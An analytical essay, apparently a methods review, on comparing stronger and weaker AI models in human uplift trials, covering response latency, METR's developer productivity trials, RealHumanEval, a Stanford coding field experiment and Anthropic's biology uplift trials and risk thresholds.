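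Speed is another clue, but people don't always see a faster answer as a better one. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used the same model, GPT-4o, with a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer. They rated the answers less thoughtful after 2 seconds (5.76 out of 7) than after 9 or 20 (6.09 and 6.11). Many of those who noticed a delay took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. The delay did not significantly affect how many requests people sent.

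A small, fast model might seem shallow simply because it's fast. In spoken-style conversation, however, speed can make a model more appealing. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), most people said they would use the fastest system.

Tan and colleagues controlled the delay by holding back each answer for a set time and then releasing the text at a fixed rate. Researchers comparing two models could do the same, but only by slowing the faster one. Even then, actual delays vary. Tan and colleagues had to exclude 63 people, about a fifth of the otherwise eligible participants, because their typical delay was more than 20% longer than intended. If this happened more often with one model than the other, the exclusions would undermine the random assignment.

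Most of the remedies have a similar cost, because a clue can also be a real strength or weakness of the model:

| Clue | Remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Match the delay and the rate at which text appears | Removes a real advantage of the faster model |
| Length and layout | Give both models the same instructions on format | May hold back a model that makes good use of long answers |
| Tone | Give both models the same instructions on style | Distinctive word choices may remain |
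| Refusals | Choose tasks that both models accept | Excludes work on which only one model will help |
| Knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model has no training data | Supply both models with the same recent documents | Hides a real weakness of the older model |
| Citations | Remove them or use one format | Makes answers harder to check |

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), a medical comparison, used answers without citations for its main analysis because the choice and style of sources might have revealed which system had answered. Leaving out citations makes sense for judging the text, but a trial of how doctors work with these tools would miss an important part of that work if they couldn't check the sources.

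Asking participants which model they think they had, as Stensrud and colleagues propose for vaccines, shows how much beliefs still differ between the arms. Suppose 60% of the new-model group and 40% of the old-model group guess "the new one", and that believing this saves a minute. Belief then saves an average of 0.6 minutes in one arm and 0.4 in the other, so the measured increment is 0.2 minutes too large. With the names on the screen, it would be a full minute too large. The error depends on the difference between the two percentages, so if 90% of both groups guessed "the new one", the effects of belief would cancel even though most of the old-model group would be wrong.

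Asking participants early which model they think they have makes their guesses less likely to depend on how well the report went, but it may prompt them to look for clues. Researchers could ask a random half early and the other half at the end, then check whether the early question changed the results. Asking participants to explain their guesses would also show which clues they used.

### When the weaker model is a step down

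People judge a model partly by what they had before. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was colder. OpenAI soon promised to let paying subscribers go back to GPT-4o (announcement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It also admitted that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" for part of a day because the software that chose between models had broken.

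A weaker-model arm can cause similar disappointment. An employee who uses this year's model at home but gets last year's in the trial has a worse assistant than usual. The trial will overstate the increment if disappointed employees put in less effort, and understate it if they secretly use their own subscriptions. The demoralization and cheating that a weaker-model arm should reduce can therefore return, particularly among heavy users.

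Disappointment seems to affect people's ratings of a model more than it affects their work, at least in short sessions. In the acronym task, Morabito and colleagues found that oversold models met people's expectations less well than undersold ones (2.06 against 2.37 on a three-point scale). Changes in people's opinion of their model were related to whether it had met their expectations, but not to the quality of their work. Over several weeks, though, disappointed people might stop using the assistant or drop out of the trial, which a single session can't show.

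Researchers can detect disappointment with the weaker model by recording what participants expect before they start, then comparing effort and dropout between participants used to stronger models and those used to weaker ones. They could avoid most of the disappointment by recruiting only people who have never used the stronger model. But those people have the most to learn about what it can do, so the trial would need a longer practice period.

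## Coding trials with a weaker-model arm

A no-AI arm has become hard to run with programmers. In METR's second trial with experienced developers, so many people avoided working without AI that METR considers the results unreliable.

### How METR's no-AI arm broke down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an early-2025 trial in which 16 developers listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. After a developer described a task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could still use search engines.

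Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

METR started again in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers (10 of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. It estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR believes the true savings were larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. Others refused to take part. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

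Withholding a few tasks can change the result a lot. One developer told METR about avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has two tasks like that and eight ordinary ones, each of which takes 5 hours by hand and 4 with AI. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 36, a saving of 55%. If the developer withholds the two big tasks, the trial shows a saving of only 20%.

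Now suppose the developer's alternative is last year's model, with which the big tasks take 8 hours each and the ordinary ones 4.5. Eight hours is easier to accept than 20, so the developer might submit all ten tasks. The trial would then measure the new model's full 31% saving over the old one. If the developer still withheld the two big tasks, the trial would measure a saving of only 11%. An older model therefore helps only if developers mind it less than working without AI, and those used to the newest agents might not.

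The second trial also had problems that an older model wouldn't have fixed. Some developers did other work while an AI agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken. Some reported that the quality of their work, such as how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they had AI. Developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

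### Reading progress from two trials

Comparing METR's two trials gives only a rough estimate of how much the tools improved. Developers in the first trial took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it, and those who returned for the second took 0.82 times as long. Dividing 0.82 by 1.19 suggests that the newer tools cut time by 31% compared with the older ones. The same calculation for the second trial's new recruits gives 19%. If the two trials are independent, the rough confidence intervals are 5% to 50% for the returning developers and 2% to 34% for the new recruits.

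Neither interval includes zero, but this is a chained comparison, and the trials differed in much more than the tools. The first figure covers all 16 original developers and the second only 10 of them. The pay was different, and by the second trial many developers were choosing their tasks to avoid the no-AI arm. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

METR could have compared the tools directly by randomly assigning each task to either the early-2025 tools or the newest ones. This would have estimated the difference between them without asking anyone to work unaided. If tasks had taken 30% less time with the newest tools, multiplying 0.70 by the 1.19 from the first trial would give 0.83, or a 17% saving compared with no AI. The 17% estimate, unlike the 30%, assumes that the older tools would have slowed the new group as much as they slowed the original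 one.

Programmers may also be losing the ability to work unaided. *Cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that engineers who depend on language models are now slower without them than engineers were before such models existed. In its hypothetical example, a task that took 8 hours in 2024 now takes 20. If the same task takes 4 hours with AI, the measured saving rises from 50% to 80% even though the AI hasn't improved. This would inflate the access effect, while withheld tasks shrink it, and there's no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. (An employer who wants to know what would happen if the AI disappeared tomorrow might not call the 80% an error at all.)

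METR has suggested six other ways to study developers' productivity:

- shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay
- data on how developers already use AI
- questionnaires
- experiments with fixed tasks
- tests of AI agents working alone
- assigning each developer to one condition for all of their tasks

None of these gives the comparison group an older model. METR has a reason to prefer other methods, since it wants to know how much AI speeds up AI research, and the gain from an older model to a newer one doesn't measure that by itself.

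METR doesn't seem to have used an older-model arm since then. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes its work on the subject from March to June 2026 as a survey, observational evidence and economic modelling, and its *Notes*, a list of informal research updates, includes no such trial up to mid-November. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR assessed research at Anthropic that autumn using internal performance data, computing power, staffing figures, surveys and about 15 interviews.

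The survey covered 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubts the size of this figure, with good reason, since the developers in its first trial were wrong even about whether AI was helping them. But METR (2026) covered something the trials missed by asking about value separately from speed, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. In a worked example from METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), the same AI raises productivity by 67%, 124% or 200%, depending on whether researchers look at people's old tasks, their new tasks or the value of what they produce. An upgrade could also change people's choice of tasks. A trial that fixes the tasks in advance, with either kind of comparison arm, leaves out whatever people gain by choosing different work.

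### Seven models and a no-AI arm

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short Python tasks as they could. They randomly assigned each person to work without AI or with one of several models, all now long out of date. Some models completed code as people typed (autocomplete), while others answered questions in a chat window.

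The models came from three levels of ability: Meta's CodeLlama with 7 billion *parameters* (the numbers a model learns during training), CodeLlama with 34 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each had an autocomplete and a chat version, and the researchers later added a chat version of GPT-4o.

People without AI averaged 400 seconds per task. With autocomplete and chat results combined, people using GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less, those using the large CodeLlama took 64 seconds less, and those using the small CodeLlama took 10 seconds more. People using GPT-4o took 60 seconds less. Only the GPT-3.5 difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), and no group completed significantly more tasks than the people without AI.

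If the small CodeLlama had been the only comparison, the researchers would have found that GPT-3.5 saved 88 seconds per task. It saved 78 seconds compared with no AI, and the 10-second difference could easily be chance.

Mozannar and colleagues also compared people's speed with the models' scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems that models solve alone. For the chat versions, the results were:

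| Upgrade | Improvement in benchmark score | Reduction in users' time per task | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CodeLlama to large CodeLlama | 19% | 22.8% | 2.8% to 38.7% |
| Large CodeLlama to GPT-3.5 | 85% | 8.3% | −11.2% to 24.6% |

The larger benchmark improvement came with the smaller time saving, and Mozannar and colleagues conclude that time savings are not proportional to benchmark gains. They are probably right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. If moving to the large CodeLlama really saved 3%, proportionality would predict a saving of about 13% from moving to GPT-3.5, and both numbers fall within their intervals. The large CodeLlama is also in both comparisons. If its users happened to be fast programmers, the saving from moving to it would look too big, and the saving from moving from it to GPT-3.5 would look too small. The researchers had planned for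 50 people per condition and ended up with about 30.

Mozannar and colleagues were surprised to find that GPT-4o's users weren't significantly faster than GPT-3.5's. They suggest that beyond a certain point, higher benchmark scores may have no practical benefit. But they recruited the GPT-4o group separately, after the model's release, so people weren't randomly assigned between it and the other groups. With groups this small, they could also have missed a useful improvement.

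As in Lee and colleagues' crossword experiment, people's opinions of the models were a poor guide to how much the models helped. Programmers accepted only 5% of the large CodeLlama's autocomplete suggestions, compared with 9% of the small one's, although they worked faster with the large one. In the chat version, the large CodeLlama took about 10 seconds to respond, twice as long as the others. Several people complained about the delay, but it did not significantly affect their performance.

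The benefit also depended on the kind of programming. People with AI took 26.3% less time to rearrange data and 17.1% less to edit existing code, but 11.4% more time to solve algorithmic puzzles. These differences are only suggestive, but they make it risky to apply an increment measured on one set of tasks to another.

### Why other coding trials can't fill the gap

Ideally, researchers could estimate increments from the many coding trials that compare a single model with no AI, by checking whether trials with better models found larger effects. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) planned such an analysis for programming but dropped it because the models varied too much and several studies did not report exactly which one they had used. A trial that identifies its tool only as "GitHub Copilot" is of little use here, since that product can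 run on many models.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, proposes timing engineers on a fixed set of tasks whenever a new coding agent comes out. With 50 tasks of about an hour each, this would cost roughly $10,000 per model. Different engineers would do each task every time, so nobody would benefit from having seen it before. This is cheap enough to do regularly, but an apparent difference between two models could instead be due to the engineers who tested them. Hiring twice as many engineers for each round and randomly giving half of them the previous agent would address this, but would roughly double the cost.

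### The Stanford field experiment

In August 2026, Bennett and colleagues at Stanford University ran a much larger trial, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (2026), with both a no-AI arm and a weaker-model arm. They randomized 6,806 employees of an Indian IT services and consulting firm and expected about 5,000 to turn up on the day. The registry entry, last updated on 10 August 2026, describes the design and contains no results.

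The weaker-model arm could use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, only with Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model. The stronger arm could also use Copilot with two larger models, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus.

| Employees | No AI | Haiku only | Haiku, Sonnet and Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, on a technical leadership track | 307 | 614 | 616 |
| Developers | 542 | 1,084 | 1,087 |
| Non-coders, for example in sales | 0 | 1,279 | 1,277 |
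| Total | 849 | 2,977 | 2,980 |

If attendance was as expected, the two AI arms are large enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.08 standard deviations, roughly half the size of the 3-minute increment in the office trial.

Participants worked for two 3.5-hour blocks with a break in between. In each block, they had seven tasks that added features to the firm's own document-management software. The firm had never published the code online, so the models couldn't have seen it in training. Participants could submit their work as often as they liked, and each time the platform ran hidden tests on it and reported only how many it had passed. The main outcome is the share of available points a person earned in a block, with two points for each test of a core function and one for each test of an unusual case.

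Bennett and colleagues also varied how they described the tasks. In one block, participants got formal specifications that spelled out every rule. In the other, they had to work out the rules from transcripts of interviews in which a non-technical colleague explained their needs. Half the participants started with the specifications and half with the interviews.

The design avoids much of what went wrong in METR's second trial. Participants couldn't withhold tasks, because everyone got the same ones, and they couldn't stay away to avoid the no-AI arm, because they learned which tools they had only when they first logged in. The scores also come from tests instead of people's own records of their time. The design combines three of METR's six suggestions: a short intensive experiment, fixed tasks and one condition per person. A no-AI arm can evidently still work in coding when an employer organizes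 the day, although some people may have put in little effort once they saw that they had no assistant.

Participants' beliefs about their assistant are harder to control. The firm had removed everyone's usual AI tools without notice, so people accustomed to a strong model may have been disappointed to find only Haiku. Copilot normally displays the names of its models, which would tell regular users how good their assistant was. Participants also worked at the firm's sites on the same day, so someone with Haiku could have asked a colleague with Opus for help. Disappointment and help from colleagues would probably bias the increment in opposite directions.

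### Nine hypotheses

Bennett and colleagues registered nine predictions:

- AI will raise scores, and the stronger arm will gain more than the weaker one.
- AI will help less when the requirements come from an interview, especially in the stronger arm.
- AI will help people more if they have more coding knowledge, career experience, time spent coding at work, AI expertise, fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) or working memory. These are six separate hypotheses, and each also predicts a stronger pattern with the stronger AI.
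- The benefit of AI will increase more with cognitive traits (fluid intelligence and working memory) than with knowledge and experience.

The predictions about skill and experience are bold. Becker and colleagues note that earlier research tended to find larger benefits for less experienced workers, and in Merali's translation trial, slower translators gained more from better models. Hard tasks and hidden tests could reverse that pattern, because a knowledgeable person may notice an error that a novice would submit.

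If experts in using AI gain the most from the stronger arm, as predicted, this may be because they make better use of Opus. It may also be because they put less effort into the weaker arm, since they are the people most likely to have felt let down by Haiku.

The researchers plan a separate regression for each block. Testing nine hypotheses in two blocks requires at least 18 tests, and about one of those would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if AI had no effect. A result that appears in both blocks will be much more convincing than a result in only one.

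### A menu against a single model

Because the stronger arm offers three models, comparing it with the weaker arm estimates the effect of giving people access to Sonnet and Opus as well as Haiku, not how much better Opus is than Haiku. Suppose people would score 50 out of 100 with Haiku and 60 if they used Opus for everything. If they use Opus for half of their tasks and Haiku for the rest, they might average 55, and the trial would measure only half of the difference between the models.

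People might not use the best model because they don't know which one it is or because they prefer a faster one. Participants in both AI arms also had $100 of AI credit per block. Larger models usually cost more per request, so someone who relied on Opus could run out of credit or limit their use to avoid running out.

A menu of models can also help for reasons other than including a better model. When Haiku fails at a task, a person in the stronger arm can ask Sonnet, which may make different mistakes. People with three equally good models could therefore do better than people with only one of them.

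The comparison suits a company deciding how many of the models to pay for, but measuring the value of a better model would have required a fourth arm with only Opus. Records of which model people chose can't replace that arm because, as Hua points out about coding in general, people who save their hardest tasks for the strongest model will make that model look less productive.

### Tasks that Opus had already solved

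The firm's engineers and the researchers developed 20 tasks and used 14. They removed any task that the strongest available model solved at the first attempt from the pasted formal specification alone. This keeps participants from earning full marks by copying and pasting, but it also removes the tasks that the strongest model does best, which could shrink the increment.

How much it shrinks depends on what Haiku's users would have done with the missing tasks. Suppose that six tasks went for this reason, and that on the remaining 14 people average 60 points in the stronger arm and 50 in the weaker one. On the six missing tasks, people in the stronger arm would have scored 100:

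| Haiku users' average on the six missing tasks | Increment on all 20 tasks | Increment on the 14 tasks used |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 19 | 10 |
| 80 | 13 | 10 |
| 100 | 7 | 10 |

The trial understates the increment if Haiku's users would have struggled with the missing tasks, and overstates it if they would have solved them just as easily. Everyday coding may be closer to the second case. Hua suspects that better models made little difference to developers' merged code because the developers mostly gave their agents tasks that the older model could already do. Bennett and colleagues could partly test this at little cost by giving Haiku the discarded tasks and seeing how many it solves alone.

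Mozannar and colleagues had taken a milder approach. They chose a set of tasks that no model could solve completely, but included some that were easy for the models. This leaves room for people to contribute without excluding all the work that AI already does well.

### Non-coders without a control group

The 2,556 non-coders make up more than a third of the people in the trial, and none of them worked without AI. Bennett and colleagues thought it would be unfair and demotivating to ask people who can't program to spend a day programming unaided. Instead, they assigned these employees a score of zero for programming without AI.

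Zero is a reasonable guess for the non-coders' unaided score, but it may be too low. If they average 25 points with Haiku, this method puts their access effect at 25. Some people in sales can program a little, and if the group would have averaged 5 points unaided, the true effect would be 20. The assumed scores also have no random variation, so treating them as real measurements makes the access effect look more precise than it is. Giving the least knowledgeable people the lowest possible unaided score makes their benefit from AI look as large as it can be, which works against the researchers' own prediction about coding knowledge.

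The increment doesn't have this problem, because non-coders were randomly assigned to Haiku or the full menu. The difference between their scores is therefore a fair estimate of what the larger models add for people who can't program. Here the weaker-model arm let the researchers run an experiment that they were unwilling to run with a no-AI arm.

### What people add to the models

Bennett and colleagues also have each model attempt every task alone 18 times, with three repetitions for each combination of three prompts and two versions of the requirements. Subtracting a model's solo score from the score of people who used it estimates what the people contributed.

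In Merali's experiment with consultants, analysts and managers, this difference was positive for weak models and negative for strong ones. The Stanford trial could show whether the same happens in programming, where people can check their work against tests. If the non-coders do as well with the stronger menu as the developers do, coding knowledge adds little on these tasks. If the non-coders only match the models working alone, they are probably handing the task to the model.

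The comparison is fair only if the models working alone get the same chances as the people. Participants can submit repeatedly and see how many tests they pass, so a person who knows nothing about programming could outscore a model limited to a single attempt just by asking their own model to try again. To separate human judgement from the benefit of feedback, the researchers would need to let the models working alone see their test results and resubmit too.

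If the models' solo scores fall sharply when the requirements come as a rambling interview transcript, but the scores of people using those models fall only slightly, then the people are contributing by working out what the colleague wanted. A better model might do some of that work itself, in which case the upgrade would raise the models' solo scores more than the scores of the people using them.

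## Biology uplift trials and the choice of baseline in risk assessment

Misjudging how much a new model adds has more serious consequences in biology than in software, where a firm would buy the wrong subscription. Developers use biology uplift trials to decide how tightly to guard a new model, because a model that helps legitimate researchers could also help someone cause an outbreak. In these trials, volunteers attempt a written task with or without the model, and experts mark the results.

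Anthropic has run such trials on successive models and publishes the results in *system cards*, the documents that developers issue with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. The cards contain a few comparisons between a stronger model and a weaker one, but all are small and most are chained.

### A stronger model, a weaker model and one control group

The simplest comparison appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan. One group had only basic internet resources, a second had those plus Sonnet 4, and a third had those plus the stronger Opus 4. Anthropic removed the safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do.

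The group without either model averaged 25% of the available marks, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. The access effect of Opus 4 was therefore 38 points, and its increment over Sonnet 4 was 21. Sonnet 4 provided the other 17 points, less than half of the benefit, whereas Merali's translators got much of the benefit from fairly small models.

Anthropic gives these averages with margins of 11 to 13 points but doesn't define the margins. A 21-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance if they are standard deviations, but easily could be if they are standard errors. The Sonnet 4 group also used an early version of the model that was probably less capable than the final one, which would make the increment look too large.

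Participants using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, just below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had considered acceptable, while those using Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic also released Opus 4 under stricter protections than Sonnet 4, partly because it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would give dangerous help to people with basic technical training.

Anthropic had also decided that an uplift of five times or more would mean significant additional risk. But the control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. The maximum possible uplift ratio falls as people do better without the model.

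### Three models and three control groups

Anthropic used a harder task to test whether models help experts. People with PhDs wrote a detailed laboratory protocol, which graders marked against a rubric designed by the consultancy Deloitte. They also counted *critical failures*, errors serious enough to make the procedure fail, out of a possible 18. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 compares three models on this task. It gives the scores and the uplift over each trial's own internet-only control group, and dividing one by the other gives the control group's score:

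| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score with the model, out of 1 | 0.403 | 0.498 | 0.668 |
| Uplift over the control group | 1.32 times | 1.82 times | 1.97 times |
| Control group's score, by division | 0.305 | 0.274 | 0.339 |
| Points gained over the control group | 0.098 | 0.224 | 0.329 |
| Average critical failures with the model | 9.57 | 8.36 | 5.8 |

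People with Opus 4.5 scored 34% higher than people with Opus 4 (0.668 versus 0.498), but they had four days for the task instead of two. Each group had a control group with the same time limit, and the four-day controls also scored higher than the two-day controls. People with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as their controls, and people with Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as theirs. By that measure, Opus 4.5 was only 8% ahead.

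The adjustment also reverses the trend in the rate of progress. In the raw scores, the gain was 24% from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and 34% from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, so progress seems to be speeding up. After adjustment, the gains are 38% and 8%, so it seems to be slowing down.

The 8% is a chained comparison, so it relies on constancy, specifically the assumption that two extra days would have raised the Opus 4 group's score by the same 24% as the control group's, from 0.498 to about 0.617. If the extra time had added the same 0.065 points to both groups' scores, the Opus 4 group would have reached about 0.563, and Opus 4.5 would be 19% ahead. People with a model might also have gained little from the extra days, in which case most of the 34% would be a real difference between the models.

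Sampling error is a bigger problem than the choice between ratios and points. If each of the four groups had ten people and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.13, the 95% confidence interval around the 8% improvement would run from about 30% worse to 66% better.

### A score that changed between cards

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists the Opus 4.5 group's average score as 0.61, previously 0.668, and its critical failures as 5.6, previously 5.8. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. The Opus 4 figures are unchanged apart from rounding, so a new rubric applied to every group is an unlikely cause.

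Removing one participant can't explain the lower score either. The group had ten people by Anthropic's later count. If it originally had 11, the missing person would have needed to score about 1.2, and the maximum is 1. Someone may have regraded the protocols, which could also explain why the score fell even though there were slightly fewer failures.

The 0.06-point revision is enough to erase the adjusted gain. With a score of 0.61, the raw lead over Opus 4 falls from 34% to 22%. If the control group's score stayed at 0.339, the uplift falls from 1.97 to 1.80, slightly below Opus 4's 1.82. Anthropic may also have revised the control group's score, which could make the new uplift higher or lower.

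Before the trial, Anthropic had registered an uplift of more than 2 times, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, as an important sign of growing capability. Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the uplift threshold with the original score of 1.97. It would have missed by a wide margin with the other set of marks if the control group's marks didn't change.

### Why the newer Opus looked worse

Anthropic reports that people using Opus 4.6 did worse than people using its predecessor, Opus 4.5. They had an average score of 0.52 and 6.6 critical failures, compared with 0.61 and 5.6 for the Opus 4.5 group.

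Anthropic points out that the Opus 4.6 group had three days and the Opus 4.5 group had four. This difference may have mattered less than it seems to, because the next card in the series lists 16 hours of working time for both groups. The extra day would still have given people more chance to rest or think between sessions, but no more time to work.

Chance could easily have produced the reversal. If critical failures have a standard deviation of 2.5 and Opus 4.6 prevents half a failure more than Opus 4.5, then with ten people per group, the Opus 4.6 group would still have more failures about a third of the time. With that standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval around the measured difference would run from 1.4 fewer failures with Opus 4.6 to 3.4 more, and a trial would need about 98 people per group to detect a difference of one failure reliably.

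The two models may also have been about equally useful for this work. In Anthropic's automated biology tests, Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower than Opus 4.5 on two long tasks, about the same on a multiple-choice test, and higher on a set of questions meant to require creativity. A newer model may not be stronger at every task, so a researcher who uses an older model as the weaker arm should check that it is weaker at the work being studied.

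In a separate trial in the same card, Anthropic split 20 molecular biologists between a group with a model and an internet-only group, and gave them up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on new laboratory workflows. The model group scored about twice as high as the internet-only group. There was no statistically significant difference between people using Opus 4.6 and people using Opus 4.5.

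The gap between the model group and the control group shows that the task could detect the effect of help. But with about ten people per group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least 1.25 standard deviations, so it could miss quite a large gain.

### The Mythos Preview trial

In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview put a newer model, an older model and an internet-only group side by side on the protocol task. It also included five attempts by Mythos Preview working alone with extra tools, and the earlier Opus 4.5 group for reference. The internet-only group had six people. The other results were:

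| Group | Size | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| People with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 attempts | – | 4.0 |

Nominally, this is the three-arm design that separates the access effect from the increment. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unsigned wiki page, gives the internet-only group an average of 11.6 critical failures. If that's right, participants with Mythos Preview averaged 7.3 fewer failures than those without AI. Opus 4.6 would account for 5.0 of that difference and the increment for 2.3, a little under a third. The wiki's figure for Opus 4.6 differs slightly from Anthropic's, so its internet-only figure is best treated as approximate.

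Anthropic says that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group, but only that it did better "on average" than the Opus 4.6 group. If critical failures had a standard deviation of 3 in both model groups, the 95% confidence interval for the 2.3-failure difference between them would run from −0.4 to 5.0. With a standard deviation of 2, it would run from 0.5 to 4.1, which excludes zero.

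The smaller figure is plausible for the Mythos Preview group. At most two of its 12 protocols had fewer than four failures and the average was only 4.3, so its results must have been close together. An improvement over Opus 4.6 is therefore likely, but its size is very uncertain.

The arms probably did not run at the same time. The Opus 4.6 group has the same average and three-day limit as in the card from early February, and Anthropic first made a version of Mythos Preview available to its own staff on 24 February. Unless a second Opus 4.6 group had the same average, the older model's users finished before the newer model's users could start. A gap of a few weeks leaves little time for the internet or people's habits to change, but the two groups may have been recruited separately, and one may have included more skilled biologists.

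Random assignment would have guarded against this, but Anthropic's accounts of the protocol trials don't mention it. The safeguards, at least, were probably equal. The Mythos Preview groups used a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards, and the earlier cards explain that the trials of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 also used helpful-only versions. Anthropic labels only the Mythos Preview groups this way, however, so a reader could wrongly conclude that Opus 4.6 had been refusing requests.

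The model's five attempts alone had slightly fewer failures than the protocols people wrote with it. This resembles Merali's finding that people added nothing to the work of the best models, though five attempts are too few to establish it. The model also had more tools when working alone, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of involving a person.

Anthropic had meanwhile lowered the limit below which a model's number of failures would count as a warning. In the Opus 4.6 card, after consulting experts, it set the limit to 1.8 failures, from 4.5 for Opus 4.5, on the grounds that this better represented the obstacles to carrying out a complex protocol in a real laboratory. That argument is reasonable, since a single critical failure would probably ruin the procedure, and Anthropic made the change before it tested Mythos Preview. Even so, a reader who checked each model only against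 its own limit would have missed that Mythos Preview, with 4.3 failures, would have crossed the old one.

### From control groups to specialists

Anthropic does not list the protocol trial among its tests of Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026. A chemistry trial compared seven PhD chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. By the usual formula, a difference must be about 1.9 standard deviations for a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That may be enough to detect a very large effect of having the model, but the trial had no older model for comparison, so it couldn't measure what Mythos 5 added over an earlier one.

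Anthropic relied more on a planning exercise with a beneficial goal. It paired six PhD biologists, three of them specialists in the subject, with people skilled at using language models, and gave everyone Mythos 5. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model could make up for missing expertise.

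If expertise made no difference, non-specialists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The result also changed when Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, using two specialist teams and three others. The specialists did slightly better, although graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs.

This design holds the model constant and varies the people. It tests whether expertise still adds much once everyone has the model, which helps judge whether the model could replace a specialist. The most direct test of that would compare non-specialists who have the model with specialists who don't. Anthropic would have to randomize non-specialists between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 to find out whether the latter makes them more capable.

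Among experts who had tried both models, biologists rated Mythos 5.1 as equal to Mythos 5 or less helpful. Two chemists rated it as equal, and a third found it almost useless. These experts knew the subject well, but their ratings were opinions, and in several trials of everyday work people's opinions were a poor guide to how much a model had helped them.

The trials of novices that other researchers published in 2026, including the laboratory trial METR described, used internet-only control groups. They therefore estimate the effect of having access to a model, but not how much a newer model adds over an older one.

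### Small steps and a large sum

In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic warns of a "frog-boiling effect", in which small steps between models can hide a large change. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees raised the same problem about trials. Anthropic's warning was about checking whether each new model did much better than the last on a set of automated questions. Because of this problem, it declined to use the questions as strong evidence that Opus 4.5 was below a danger threshold. Anthropic's own protocol trials also show the effect.

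From Sonnet 3.7 to Mythos Preview, average critical failures went from 9.6 to 8.4, 5.6, 6.6 and 4.3. Suppose a developer had promised extra protections for any model that prevented at least three more failures than the one before it. The largest single step was 2.8, so no model would have triggered the promise, although the total fell by 5.3. If the developer had compared every model with Sonnet 3.7 instead, Opus 4.5 would have triggered it with a difference of 4.0. (The trials had different time limits, so the figures illustrate the rule better than they measure progress.)

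The same example shows a weakness of fixed comparisons. Opus 4.6 had 2.97 fewer failures than Sonnet 3.7, so it would have fallen just short of the limit that Opus 4.5 had passed. A developer that relaxed its protections for this reason would probably be responding to noise. It could avoid this by keeping protections in place until there is strong evidence against the earlier result.

Small increases in risk compound across model releases. If ten successive releases each multiplied people's chance of succeeding at a dangerous task by 1.2, users of the last model would be about six times as likely to succeed as people were before the first release, even though no single release would look alarming compared with its predecessor.

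Anthropic's current policy combines both kinds of comparison. Anthropic says it regularly publishes risk reports that assess the total risk from all its models. Between reports, it must publish a further analysis for any model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The reference point doesn't move with every release, so small gains in capability can add up until they trigger an analysis. But it does move with every analysis, so the safeguard works only if each analysis considers the total risk and not just what has changed.

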